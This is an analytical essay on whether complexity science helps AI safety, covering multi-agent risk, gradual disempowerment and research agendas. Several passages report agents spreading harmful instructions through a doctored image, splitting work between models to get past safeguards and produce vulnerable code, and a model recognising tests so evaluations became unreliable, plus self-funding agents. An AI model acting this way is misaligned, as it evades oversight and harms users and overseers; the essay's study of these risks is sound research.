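At the end, Habryka still wanted to learn about the field's successes. He accepted some of its basic premises but was unsure whether a scientific field was the right way to build on them. He also remained wary of fields preoccupied with themselves.

### Two ideas of what the field is

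One commenter replied that complexity science is physics applied to parts that interact in complicated ways, and that self-reference was never its core. The commenter said the field has its own name mainly because physics departments are reluctant to employ people who study markets. The textbook that Ammann had recommended fits this description, since its authors, including Stefan Thurner of the Complexity Science Hub, trained as physicists. The commenter thought alignment research would benefit from the same taste for real systems and general theories.

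Habryka answered by quoting David Krakauer, the president of the Santa Fe Institute, who had said in a podcast that "we have to theorize about theorizers". A hurricane would be a complex system by Simon's definition, but Krakauer does not count it as one because nothing in it encodes the world around it.

In *On Complexity Science* (2024), Garrett Baker, another alignment researcher, wrote that the same textbook had frustrated him because its general equations seemed to describe any system that changes over time. He joked that the field simulates toy scenarios, makes sweeping claims about them, and then concludes that things are hard to predict. Krakauer's definition partly won him over. Economics, neuroscience and AI now seemed to him to share the question of how particles would behave if they could think.

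A reader of *On Complexity Science* objected that a system can be unpredictable without thinking, and can think and still be predictable. Eddies in a fluid are hard to predict although fluids do not think, and anyone can predict that an employee whose salary stops will quit. This is a good objection to using Krakauer's definition to explain why some systems are hard to predict. Among other readers, one found the field "a random hodgepodge", while another would not be very surprised if complexity scientists made more progress on alignment than alignment researchers do.

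### Choosing a method for the problem

Some researchers use particular tools from the field without addressing what the field is. In a December 2023 talk, *Complex Systems View of Large-Scale AI systems*, the computer scientist Irina Rish described a formula for how a model's error changes with scale. Under ordinary scaling laws, error falls as a power of scale. With an exponent of 0.1, for example, a model ten times larger has 21% less error. The newer formula smoothly joins several power laws, so the exponent can change as scale increases. Beyond a certain size it might become 0.5, and each further tenfold increase would then reduce error by 68%. Rish said this family of curves covers nearly everything in the literature, including some abrupt transitions.

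This is the kind of precise mathematics Habryka wanted, but a formula whose slope can change wherever the slope of the data changes will fit most curves after the fact. A developer who had tested only models smaller than the size at which the change occurs would still predict a 21% improvement and see 68%. The formula would succeed if researchers could use it to predict such a change from smaller models.

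Rish also suggested that networks without the constant internal activity that brains have are much less able to act on their own. Rish called this just an opinion, and later events count against it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no such activity, although they relied on software that kept running them and on a shared message board.

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's course, *Large and Complex Systems of Agents* presents complex systems theory as a complement to game theory, the mathematics of how agents choose when their results depend on one another's choices. Students learn to recognise when each is more useful. The letter game of Flint Ashery and colleagues shows the difference. Game theory can establish that a group has no reason to leave either Q or M once everyone uses it, but it cannot predict which letter will win, because the rewards for both are identical. A model of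 how agents respond to failed matches can make that prediction. If two firms are deciding whether to delay a release, game theory is probably the better choice, because there are few players and each can reason about the other's incentives.

Interest in complexity science has continued. Kolt and colleagues brought it to regulators in 2025, and the Santa Fe Institute has planned two years of work with people who build and deploy AI, including a three-day meeting on how to measure AI. Such meetings may spread the field's vocabulary faster than its methods, as Habryka feared.

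### What predictions about AI could settle

Habryka's demand for successes is the easiest to meet. When he asked whether past growth would predict better than the complexity index, he was applying the standard that a theory succeeds only if it predicts better than a simple alternative. By that standard, the conformity experiments may count as a modest success, but the early tests of Johnson and Huo's tipping formula do not. A success that mattered for catastrophic risk would involve dangerous conduct. For example, researchers could predict how many compromised agents it would take to make a group carry out a forbidden order, then show by experiment that their prediction was more accurate than one based on testing each agent alone.

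Meeting his demand for a ratchet would take more than one correct prediction. Several groups would have to predict the same quantity and drop the theories that failed. In research on training, each group still tends to propose its own order parameter. A commenter on the dialogue suggested that researchers apply rival methods to one problem in the same computer simulation, with a clear idea beforehand of what counts as a better answer. Another commenter wanted this done for AI risk, and thought that the complex-systems view of that risk had still not been stated clearly. Without a clear statement of the view, nobody can work out what it predicts.

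No prediction could show whether complexity science is really one field or whether its practitioners will turn into advocates. The answers depend on the history and conduct of the people in it, and a developer with a reliable formula could ignore both questions. Hendrycks and Woodside's argument for safety culture matters much more, but it is harder to test. A researcher could measure whether AI companies with a better safety culture report more near misses and fix faults sooner, but would still have to judge how much that reduces the chance of extinction.

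## Multi-agent risk and gradual disempowerment

Some AI safety researchers already make interaction their main subject. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) catalogues what can go wrong when many AI agents interact. Two of its 44 authors, Jan Kulveit and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, have also described routes to catastrophe in which AI gradually weakens people's control over the economy, politics and culture. All this work draws on complexity science, but most of it lacks the numbers that would make its predictions easy to test.

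### Three failures and seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal choose incompatible actions. Conflict happens when agents with different goals fail to reach an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, as when the pricing algorithms of rival petrol stations keep prices high.

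To demonstrate miscoordination, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which tell drivers to move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to move left. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the extra training. Each specialised model had learned a good rule, so a tester who examined them separately would have found no fault. A developer who knew about the clash could easily fix it by telling both cars which country they were in.

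Seven risk factors can lead to these failures:

| Risk factor | How it causes trouble |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents with private information deceive one another or fail to reach a deal |
| Network effects | A small change in the agents or their links changes how the whole group behaves |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours undesirable behaviour |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops and unpredictability |
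| Commitment and trust | Agents miss mutual gains because they cannot trust one another, or use binding commitments to make threats |
| Emergent agency | A group acquires goals or capabilities that no member has |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents create new methods of attack and new targets |

Of the report's seven dynamics, network effects, destabilising dynamics and emergent agency draw most on complexity science. The report's concrete examples are deliberately smaller in scale than the end of civilisation. The Cooperative AI Foundation announced the report in February 2025 in *New Report* and acknowledged there that most of the seven dynamics had not yet emerged.

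### Errors and attacks that spread

Hammond and colleagues expect networks of AI agents to be faster and more densely connected than human ones, and larger because software is easy to copy. Errors can build up in such a network even if each agent makes few. In one of their experiments, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 BuzzFeed news articles in different styles, such as a humorous style or one for teenagers. After each rewrite, they tested whether the model could still answer ten factual questions about the original. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

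That is an average loss of roughly 6% of the remaining correct answers per rewrite, so testing a single rewrite would have revealed only a minor fault. However, the test did not distinguish false statements from missing details, and a human editor who turned a news story into a joke would also leave out details. The experiment shows that losses accumulate over repeated rewrites, but it does not show that they accumulate faster with AI than with human editors.

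Attacks can spread much faster. Hammond and colleagues describe work by Gu and colleagues, who simulated up to a million agents that could read images and text. A single doctored image could start an infection, with compromised agents passing harmful instructions to others during routine exchanges. The number of steps needed to compromise the whole network grew only with the logarithm of its size. If the number of compromised agents doubled at every step, for example, the attack would reach a thousand agents in about 10 steps and a million in about 20.

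Complexity science can contribute methods as well as vocabulary to the study of attacks that spread between AI agents. A model of such an attack can track the share of agents compromised, with the strength of the feedback measured as the number of other agents that each compromised agent infects. If that number is below one, the attack dies out, as an epidemic would. Operators could measure the attack's doubling time in a test network and use it to decide how quickly they would need to disconnect agents. The model would be wrong if attacks regularly died out when the number was well above one.

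The links in a network can also change. AI agents might prefer to deal with other AI agents because they respond faster or cost less. In one online forum, bots that were meant to enrich the discussion talked among themselves and sidelined the human participants. Hammond and colleagues call this example harmless, but a similar preference in trade could give AI systems a more central role than anyone intended. They recommend tracking how often AI systems deal with people and with one another. They use the concept of a phase transition here but not the method, since they do not say how strong the preference would have to be before a network changed abruptly.

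### Agents that adapt to one another

To analyse destabilising dynamics, Hammond and colleagues treat a group of learning agents as a dynamical system. The agents' strategies are the variables, and parameters such as the learning rate determine how the strategies change. Even very simple agents may never reach a stable state. Suppose agents A and B each choose heads or tails in every round. A copies B's last choice, while B picks the opposite of A's last choice. The pair cycles through all four combinations every four rounds, for ever.

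More sophisticated learning does not necessarily prevent this. In Q-learning, a standard method, a program learns from experience which actions earn the most reward. Under modest conditions, a single agent using it is certain to find the best strategy, but several agents with partly conflicting goals can keep changing strategies in a cycle. Such cycles are often harmless, but they can defeat rules that rely on agents reaching stable strategies. In one kind of auction, bidding what an item is worth to you is always the best choice in theory, yet automated bidders may never learn to do so.

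Some systems are chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow until long-range prediction becomes impossible. In many mathematical models of learning agents, chaos becomes typical as the number of agents rises. Hammond and colleagues knew of no example of this chaos among the leading AI systems of early 2025. Researchers could test for it by running the same population twice from almost identical starting points and measuring how quickly the two runs diverge. If larger populations diverged no faster than small ones, that would be evidence against applying the result to modern agents.

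Hammond and colleagues' main real-world example is the crash of May 2010, in which the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Trading volume was almost eight times that at the same time the day before. Later studies concluded that high-speed algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it. A stock exchange can stop trading for a few minutes with little harm, and Hammond and colleagues suggest similar enforced pauses for AI agents. Pauses would be much harder to arrange for agents balancing a power grid or fighting a battle, because stopping could itself be dangerous. A feedback loop in a war is therefore a more plausible route to catastrophe than one in a market, but the evidence on such loops comes mostly from markets and small games.

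### Goals that belong to a group

Hammond and colleagues explain emergent agency with termites, much as Steinhardt used ants to explain emergent goals. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in attributing a goal to a system only when that helps predict its behaviour. By that standard, a colony can have the goal of building a mound even though no termite does. They imagine moderation bots on a social network that together gradually shift users' political views, although each bot is programmed only to increase engagement or remove unwanted posts.

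Nobody has shown that collective agency emerges among advanced AI agents. Hammond and colleagues wrote that they knew of no examples, and their section on emergent agency is the only one on the seven risk factors without a case study. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is better evidence for collective capabilities than for collective goals, because most of the agents were trying to pass tests that each already had reason to pass.

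Combining models can also make them more dangerous without any emergence. When Jones and colleagues asked individual models to write vulnerable computer code, the models succeeded less than 3% of the time. The success rate rose to 43% when the researchers divided the work between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model without them. Hammond and colleagues class this as accumulation, since the result is a sum of what each model can do. A developer that tests only its own model will therefore underestimate what an attacker can do with several.

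Emergent agency is still a concept borrowed from other fields. Hammond and colleagues give no number of agents or density of links at which a group would acquire a goal, and they describe existing methods of measuring emergence as resource-intensive and unproven. A researcher could still test the claim that a particular group of agents has a goal of its own by blocking its usual route to that goal. A group with such a goal should find another route, much as termites repair a damaged mound. If the behaviour simply stopped, there would be little reason to attribute a goal to the group.

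### The Prague group and PIBBSS

Kulveit co-founded the Alignment of Complex Systems group at Charles University in Prague. According to MATS's *Jan Kulveit*, he trained in physics and complex networks and modelled the Covid-19 pandemic. The group studies how AI systems interact with one another and with people. The Center for Theoretical Study's *Natural and artificial intelligence* lists complex network theory, ecology and active inference among its sources. Active inference is the theory that living things act to keep what they sense close to what they predict.

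Nora Ammann of PIBBSS belongs to the same group. When Foresight Institute published *Nora Ammann*, her programme's full name was Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems. It supports research on parallels between natural and artificial intelligence, an approach Ammann defended in her dialogue with Habryka. These descriptions establish that complexity science is part of AI safety research, but researchers don't necessarily use the methods listed on a web page in every paper. The paper on gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and Ammann wrote with four other researchers, for example, has no network model.

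### How people could lose influence gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose influence over society without any AI system seizing power. The economy, culture and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, boycott companies and go on strike. But these institutions also need people in order to function, and Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is a large part of the reason they serve people. It is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

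People earn money by working and spend it on what they want. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to labour. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to others. If AI can do nearly all mental work, workers may have no other tasks to move to. Companies that keep people in charge would lose business to companies that do not, and young people would have less reason to spend years learning skills that AI might soon replace.

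People could lose economic influence even while getting richer. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while the share of it that people control falls from 100% to 20%. They control twice as much wealth as before, but other interests direct four-fifths of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people cannot afford necessities.

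Culture depends on people because ideas spread through human minds. An ideology that ruined its followers usually declined with them, which limited the damage. If AI systems could create ideas and pass them to one another, a harmful ideology could spread without healthy human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give an early and mostly harmless example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody, sometimes hostile personality and called itself Sydney. News stories and social media posts about Sydney then entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could make even another company's model behave the same way.

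Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Even a dictator needs soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue and can often ignore their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and used automated police could depend on its people even less. However, Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one through decades of large oil revenues. This suggests that institutions can outlast the dependence that helped create them, at least while officials and soldiers are human.

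### Why other institutions might not correct the drift

Kulveit and colleagues argue that voters may not be able to use the government to correct an economy that has stopped serving people, because the economy can influence voters and the government too. For decades, tobacco companies used their wealth to shape laws and attitudes. Correcting one system can also leave people more dependent on another. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would no longer rely on wages, but the government would gain power over them just when it had less need of their work and taxes.

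Kulveit and colleagues present these effects in words and in a diagram of arrows, without equations. A simple model with invented numbers shows why the strength of each arrow matters. Let x be the share of human influence that people have lost in each of the three systems. Every year, automation removes a further 2 percentage points, and institutions win back 10% of whatever people have lost. Each system also suffers a further loss equal to a fraction c of the loss in each of the other two. The yearly change in x is then

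0.02 + 2cx − 0.1x

The loss stops at 20% if the systems do not affect one another (c = 0), at 25% if c is 0.01, and at 50% if c is 0.03. People lose all their influence only if c is 0.04 or more, so systems can make one another worse without causing a catastrophe.

But Kulveit and colleagues also expect corrections to weaken as people lose influence. In the model, the last term becomes 0.1x(1 − x), so institutions win back a smaller share of the lost influence as x rises. People then eventually lose all their influence, even when c is only 0.01. The loss begins at 2 percentage points a year, slows to 0.4 points once people have lost 40% of their influence, and then speeds up again. With these numbers, the whole process takes over a century, and around the middle an observer might easily conclude that society had adapted.

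The conclusion thus depends on rates that nobody has measured. Kulveit and colleagues leave the question of where any tipping point lies to future research, and name complexity science as one field that might help. So far their argument borrows concepts from it, mainly feedback and interdependence. They propose useful measurements, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of new laws, but they do not specify what values would show that they were wrong.

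Researchers could test the claim about dependence by comparing countries that automate at different speeds. The claim would look weaker if governments that drew much of their revenue from AI continued to fund schools, hold competitive elections and obey their courts. This evidence would arrive slowly, and possibly too late if the loss of human influence were hard to reverse.

### Attempts at a formal model

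*Gradual Disempowerment* graphs what would happen to wages if the share of tasks that only people can do fell to zero within a fixed time. The graph is inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. Wages grow at first, because people are still essential for the remaining tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, rising wages in the early years would not be evidence against gradual disempowerment. But the graph covers only wages, and people can also keep influence through votes and property.

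Ishizaki and Sugiyama (2025) model AI systems that improve themselves until they reach a technological singularity, a point after which progress is too fast for people to follow or control. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, quotes their assumption that nothing external except limited resources disrupts the process. It finds that several accounts of gradual disempowerment also assume uninterrupted AI progress. This is a significant weakness because a war, recession or political backlash could interrupt progress, and the instability these accounts predict would make such interruptions more likely.

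*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns the scenario into a flowchart in which AI with general abilities comes into wide use and displaces workers, who then cannot afford what they need to survive. The flowchart shows the order of events and where to intervene, for example by meeting people's basic needs after they lose their jobs. But it has no rates, so it cannot be used to predict whether one stage will lead to the next.

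Research on individuals is closer to measuring disempowerment. *Who's in Charge* (2026) looks for it in how people use language models. Its definition includes people who come to hold a distorted view of reality, but not those who simply defer to a chatbot's good advice. The paper distinguishes this individual disempowerment from the more permanent, society-wide loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with autonomous agents. Counting harmful conversations could reveal a trend, but it would not show whether voters or workers had lost power.

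*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it, even for military systems alone. With a clear definition, researchers might detect a decline in human control by following the same organisation over several years. For example, they could record how often officers overrule an AI system's recommendations and how often the officers were right to do so. A fall in the rate of overruling would not be enough to show a loss of control, because the recommendations might have improved.

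### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. Decisive risk is the usual fear of an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. Accumulative risk comes from smaller harms that weaken society until a shock it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor. Her account of accumulative risk links harms that researchers often treat separately, such as misinformation and job losses, to the end of civilisation.

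Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis to trace how a disturbance begins in one part of a system, spreads through a network and grows through feedback until the system crosses a threshold. She applies this to the economy, politics and the military in a scenario set in 2040, where AI-generated fakes have made public debate nearly impossible and criminals use household devices to attack power grids. Governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Private laboratories are using AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Including the pathogens weakens the scenario as an example of accumulation, since a sufficiently deadly one could cause a catastrophe even in a healthy society.

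Kasirzadeh borrows concepts from complexity science and cites several of the scientists behind the models of cascades and tipping points, including Buldyrev, Helbing and Scheffer, but does not use their equations. She gives no feedback strengths, explicitly leaves the values of critical thresholds to other work, and says that the time axis on her graph is only illustrative. If AI is weakening society's resilience, as she hypothesizes, recovery from similar shocks should take longer as the harms build up. Researchers could test this by timing how long hospitals take to restore services after comparable cyberattacks. If recovery times stayed the same or fell as AI-related harms increased, the hypothesis would lose support.

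In Kasirzadeh's scenario, institutions become fragile and finally break. Kulveit and colleagues describe almost the opposite failure, gradual disempowerment, in which institutions may work better than ever, with less crime and faster growth, but stop serving people. Longer recovery times after shocks would therefore be evidence for Kasirzadeh's account, but quick recovery from every shock would not rule out gradual disempowerment. The remedies also differ, because backup systems that make an automated economy more resilient could make it less dependent on people.

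Kyle Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* classifies structural risks by cause rather than outcome. Its categories are social conditions that exist before an AI system arrives, features of the AI systems themselves, and harmful feedback loops between the two. For example, rivalry between two countries might lead their armies to adopt AI that reacts faster than commanders can, and each country's faster weapons would then intensify the rivalry. Kilian recommends studying such loops with scenarios and simulations. The classification borrows concepts from complex systems science but doesn't specify feedback strengths or thresholds. No observation could refute it, because it only provides categories for causes, but a prediction based on it, such as that a particular arms race will escalate, could be wrong.

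### Whether the owners of aligned AI could correct the drift

The most serious objection to the gradual disempowerment argument is that people would still own or direct the AI systems. If aligned, the systems would do what these people asked, including warning them if they were losing influence and helping them regain it. A government could tell its AI advisers to protect elections, and shareholders could tell a company's AI managers to keep people in charge.

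Kulveit and colleagues reply that each AI system could follow its instructions while society as a whole drifted away from what people want. AI labour would be too fast, extensive and complex for people to supervise closely. Anyone who insisted on human control would be at a disadvantage against rivals who did not, and a country that gave up some growth to protect its citizens' influence might lose power to faster-growing countries. They also cite Millidge's argument that ownership is not enough to keep power when technology changes quickly. English landowners held most of the wealth before the industrial revolution, but entrepreneurs overtook them.

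The strength of this reply depends on how much keeping people in control would hold a firm back. Suppose it cut the firm's growth from 10% to 8% a year. After 20 years, a rival that started at the same size but had handed over control would be about 44% larger. That is a serious disadvantage, but a government would have time to require both firms to keep people in control. If human control halved a firm's output, the firm might not last a year. No government can impose such a rule on every country, so Kulveit and colleagues are right to stress international agreement.

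The landowners are a less convincing precedent because their influence passed to other people. If the owners of AI kept control of it, a small group could end up ruling everyone else. That would be terrible for most of humanity, and perhaps permanent, but it is a different outcome from people handing power to AI systems. The objection is therefore stronger against the claim that all people will lose influence than against the claim that most will.

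Aligned AI could also make coordination easier. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates to represent people's interests and keep up with faster negotiations, and better tools for forecasting and bargaining. They regard limits on AI's influence mostly as a way to gain time, and say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. But their argument that competition will defeat every attempt at correction holds only if AI speeds up competition more than it helps people reach and enforce agreements, and nobody has measured either effect.

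Even a large loss of influence would not necessarily be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules. Disempowerment would be permanent only if people lost both their practical influence and every realistic means of getting it back. Citizens who rely on AI for medicine, law and food would have lost neither if they could still replace the people in charge and change how the systems work.

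Kulveit and colleagues think that the loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible, and might end in extinction if people could no longer command the resources they need to live. They quote the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, whose personal judgement was that extinction through a gradual handover of control had a 50% chance of happening, with most of the risk in the 2030s. The claim of irreversibility most needs evidence, and governments could gather some now by periodically taking important functions back from AI systems, as a test, and recording whether officials still had the skills, legal powers and political support to run them.

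## How far safety agendas, reports and textbooks use complexity science

Gradual disempowerment, cascades and failures among groups of agents now appear in documents that introduce newcomers to AI safety or advise governments on what to study. Two of these, a 2025 textbook chapter and a 2026 international research agenda, use concepts from complexity science but almost none of its methods.

### A textbook chapter and a research agenda

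*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of the textbook AI Safety Atlas, gives students a survey of the dangers of AI. Grey and Segerie both work at the French Center for AI Safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is a research agenda that came out of a conference in Singapore in May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of leading AI companies and government safety institutes. The agenda sets out what they broadly agreed on, and covers technical research but not AI policy.

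| | Grey and Segerie | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Behaviour that nobody can predict by studying components in isolation | Mostly unexpected failures and side effects |
| Tipping points | In the main text, without values | Not discussed |
| Cascades | In the main text, with the 2010 market crash as the example | In teams of agents and across society |
| Multi-agent effects | In markets and infrastructure, and in a story about automated firms | A research priority, to be studied with theory, simulation and field tests |
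| Main sources for these ideas | AI researchers, a neuroscientist and a paper on banking crises | AI researchers and safety engineers |
| Methods from complexity science | None in the discussion of systemic risk | None |

### Optional reading for students

Grey and Segerie divide AI risks by cause into misuse, misalignment and systemic risk. They say that systemic risks can arise even if each AI system works as designed, which is the central claim of the complexity scientists. They give systemic risk about 14 pages, as many as misalignment.

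In a box marked "optional note", Grey and Segerie list five properties of complex systems: emergence, feedback loops, non-linearity, self-organisation and agent-agnosticism. Agent-agnosticism means that harm can arise whatever the agents' goals are. It is not a standard property of complex systems, and they take it from the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch.

The label is weak evidence of how much they value the subject. They also use it for boxes on astronomical suffering, the loss of human purpose and the Collingridge dilemma, and they discuss tipping points and cascades outside the box. But a student who skips the box will read about critical thresholds without the explanation of why a small change can have a large effect.

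They also oversimplify their main example of a cascade, the crash of May 2010, by attributing it only to trading algorithms reacting to one another.

Grey and Segerie leave most sudden collapses to an appendix and concentrate on slower harms: the loss of shared facts, the concentration of power, mass unemployment, values that nobody can later change, and growing dependence on AI. They warn that dependence becomes self-reinforcing after "critical thresholds", but do not say where those thresholds are or how to notice one approaching.

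When these documents do give numbers for systemic risk, they take them from economics. They cite a forecast that puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about 33% within 20 years and 67% within a century. They also cite a study of facial recognition, in which firms that won government surveillance contracts went on to produce almost 50% more software. That study measures one link in a feedback loop, from government contracts to software production. To establish the whole loop, researchers would also have to show that better software strengthens a government's control and leads it to buy more.

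"The Production Web", a story in the appendix adapted from work by Critch and Stuart Russell, shows what a method could add. An automated steel maker asks hundreds of suppliers for quotes. Automated suppliers answer in seconds and human ones take hours, so the steel maker soon buys only from automated suppliers. Firms that deal with each other this way form closed loops, and people lose control of the economy.

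Suppose automating costs a firm 3 units and gains it 10 if all its trading partners have automated, and proportionally less if only some have (the numbers are invented). Automating is then profitable only if more than 30% of its partners have automated. Automation would tend to stall below that share and would spread to nearly every firm above it. A regulator who knew the threshold could measure how close an industry was to it. The story gives no threshold, so readers can learn of the danger from it but can't use it to judge whether the danger is near.

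Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery. Mass unemployment could fit that definition without killing many people. A permanent loss of human influence belongs to their more severe category, existential risk. The slow harms matter most for human survival if they lead to such a loss.

### Cascades in the Singapore Consensus

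Bengio and colleagues treat failures among interacting agents as a separate research problem. They point out that a self-driving car that has learned to drive safely among human drivers may be unsafe among other self-driving cars, which behave differently. They want teams of agents to avoid cascading failures, and they expect some future disruptions to spread through society, but they do not model how any cascade would unfold.

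Most of the work they cite on interacting agents is AI research, including the report by Hammond and colleagues. They see progress in multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error alongside other programs, but note that nobody has yet applied these techniques to the leading AI systems. They also want researchers to design markets, reputation systems and contracts for AI agents, and cite Tomašev and colleagues on this approach.

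Bengio and colleagues use "threshold" to mean a limit that people choose, such as a level of hacking ability that should trigger extra safeguards. A tipping point is different because its position depends on how the system behaves. In one of the conformity examples, a group drifted into the trap when more than about 72% of its members supported the opinion they were biased against. An alarm set at 80% would have gone off only after the group had passed the tipping point.

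These sources describe one kind of early warning. Researchers analysed a Reddit forum about ChatGPT and found that posts about attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before journalists reported the problem. Such data are useful and easy to collect, but they revealed a harm that was already happening. The slowing recovery that ecologists look for is meant to give warning before a system changes.

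Their most striking borrowing from ecology is the fear that some AI systems may become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace". They report that some agents already earn cryptocurrency to pay their own running costs. An ecologist would ask how many such agents the environment could support. If all of them together could earn $100,000 a day and each cost $20 a day to run, at most 5,000 could support themselves, or 10,000 if the cost halved. This limit would not hold if agents stole computing power. Researchers could start measuring earnings, costs and thefts now, while there are few such agents. Whether a large population of agents would be catastrophic would depend on what they did and whether people could shut them down.

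Bengio and colleagues have taken more from safety engineering. Citing experience with nuclear reactors and aircraft, they want auditors to examine both a company's model and how the company responds when it finds a problem in it. They have also added societal resilience to their three other areas of research, which are risk assessment, development and control, because growing misuse and malfunctions showed that prevention was not enough. Resilience includes absorbing damage and recovering from it, which Buldyrev and colleagues' network model omits. Hendrycks and Woodside's practical advice from 2022 has therefore spread further than their claims about complex systems theory.

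### What complexity researchers take from alignment

Complexity researchers have also used findings from AI safety research, mostly about single models. Kolt and colleagues used the insecure-code experiments, and Krakauer and colleagues used Anthropic's work on tracing how a model produces its answers.

The clearest gap is deception, which is a central concern of alignment research but is missing from the main quantitative models of complexity science. In the cascade model, a power station either works or fails. In the conformity experiments, even the stubborn adversaries openly state the opinion they support. Johnson and Huo's formula predicts when a reply will turn bad but does not show whether a model is hiding something.

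This omission could undermine the predictions of De Marzo and colleagues, which rely on measurements of single agents. Suppose a model has a bias of 0.2 and shows a conformity of 1 when it recognises a test, but 2 in ordinary use. By their formula, no group with a conformity of 1 can get stuck, so a tester would predict that every group would return to its preferred opinion. In ordinary use, a group of the same agents could get stuck on the opposite opinion.

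An AI model could realistically recognize a test and behave differently because of it. Bengio and colleagues report that when Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, tested Claude Opus 4.6, the model remarked on being tested so often that Apollo concluded the results were not reliable evidence of alignment. Nobody has shown that this awareness changes how much a model conforms. A researcher could find out by comparing the same agents in obvious tests and in realistic tasks.

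The reverse gap has shrunk, because Bengio and colleagues now ask for tests of groups of agents as well as single models. But they lack a way to decide which groups to test. An evaluator cannot try every mix of agents, and a theory that predicted where behaviour would change could narrow the search.

### Closed meetings and outside money

The two fields have more contact at meetings than in publications. From 1 to 3 June 2026, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the Santa Fe Institute co-sponsored a meeting in Santa Fe. The Santa Fe Institute's announcement, *AI and Multi-scale Human Intelligence*, describes the subject as the effect of AI on individuals, organisations and societies. The organisers planned to discuss how AI might erode human expertise and who is responsible when people and AI systems make political decisions together. They hoped to identify where society needs new forms of oversight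 or a "redistribution of power", including steps that leaders at the meeting could take.

These questions are close to those raised by gradual disempowerment, although the announcement does not mention catastrophe or extinction. The meeting was closed to the public, which may have helped company staff to speak frankly but makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether it changed anything. Four of the six organisers worked for the two companies, so good ideas from the meeting can quickly reach the people who build AI. But the companies could also lose power in a redistribution, so a public account of what the participants proposed and what the companies did about it would be valuable.

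The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, paid part of the cost through its Emergent Political Economies grant to the institute. The grant's name and the programme both suggest an interest in institutions and the economy, so the grant is only weak evidence that funders want complexity scientists to work on catastrophic risk.

An earlier meeting, also closed to the public, was further from that subject. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, spoke on a 45-minute panel in New York on 6 November 2025 about how firms and markets can handle technological risk. According to Santa Fe Institute's *The Age of Disruption*, participants used complexity science as a "lingua franca", a common language across fields. The organisers argued that planning by logic fails when nobody can foresee which technologies will come next. That is a reason to prepare for surprises, but it does not help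 estimate how bad a surprise from AI could be.

Judging by citations, the main complexity paper on AI governance seems to have had a modest reception so far. Kolt and colleagues published it in the journal *Patterns* on 8 August 2025. A copy of the Hebrew University's page for the paper from 26 June 2026 shows six citations in Scopus, a database of academic publications. However, the paper had been out for less than 11 months, and Scopus is a poor guide to influence on AI safety, where much of the discussion takes place in preprints, company reports and online forums. The count would also exclude any use of the paper by officials drafting rules.

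### How much two documents can show

A textbook chapter and a consensus report can show that educated people now meet the idea of systemic AI risk early, and that a writer can explain it without equations from complexity science, but two documents are too few to show how common such explanations are. Even if half of all such documents used a method from complexity science, two chosen at random would both lack one 25% of the time. These two are also not a random sample, and they share sources, such as Hendrycks's textbook and the report on multi-agent risks.

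Each kind of document also tends to leave out new methods. Textbook writers avoid mathematics that beginners do not need, and a report that needs broad agreement from over 100 people is unlikely to include a disputed formula. A company could be using models of cascades in its own safety work without this appearing in either document. Technical papers and companies' internal tests would be better evidence of which methods researchers use.

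### Doubt, different fears or separate venues

Doubt about the methods of complexity science could explain why safety researchers use its concepts without them. Oliver Habryka's demand for successes is still mostly unmet, and the conformity experiments, which come closest to meeting it, date from 2026, after Grey and Segerie had published their chapter. But researchers evidently do not require a tested model before they take a danger seriously. Grey and Segerie adopt Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risk, although she gives no values for her thresholds, and Bengio and colleagues cite the argument for gradual disempowerment, which has no equations.

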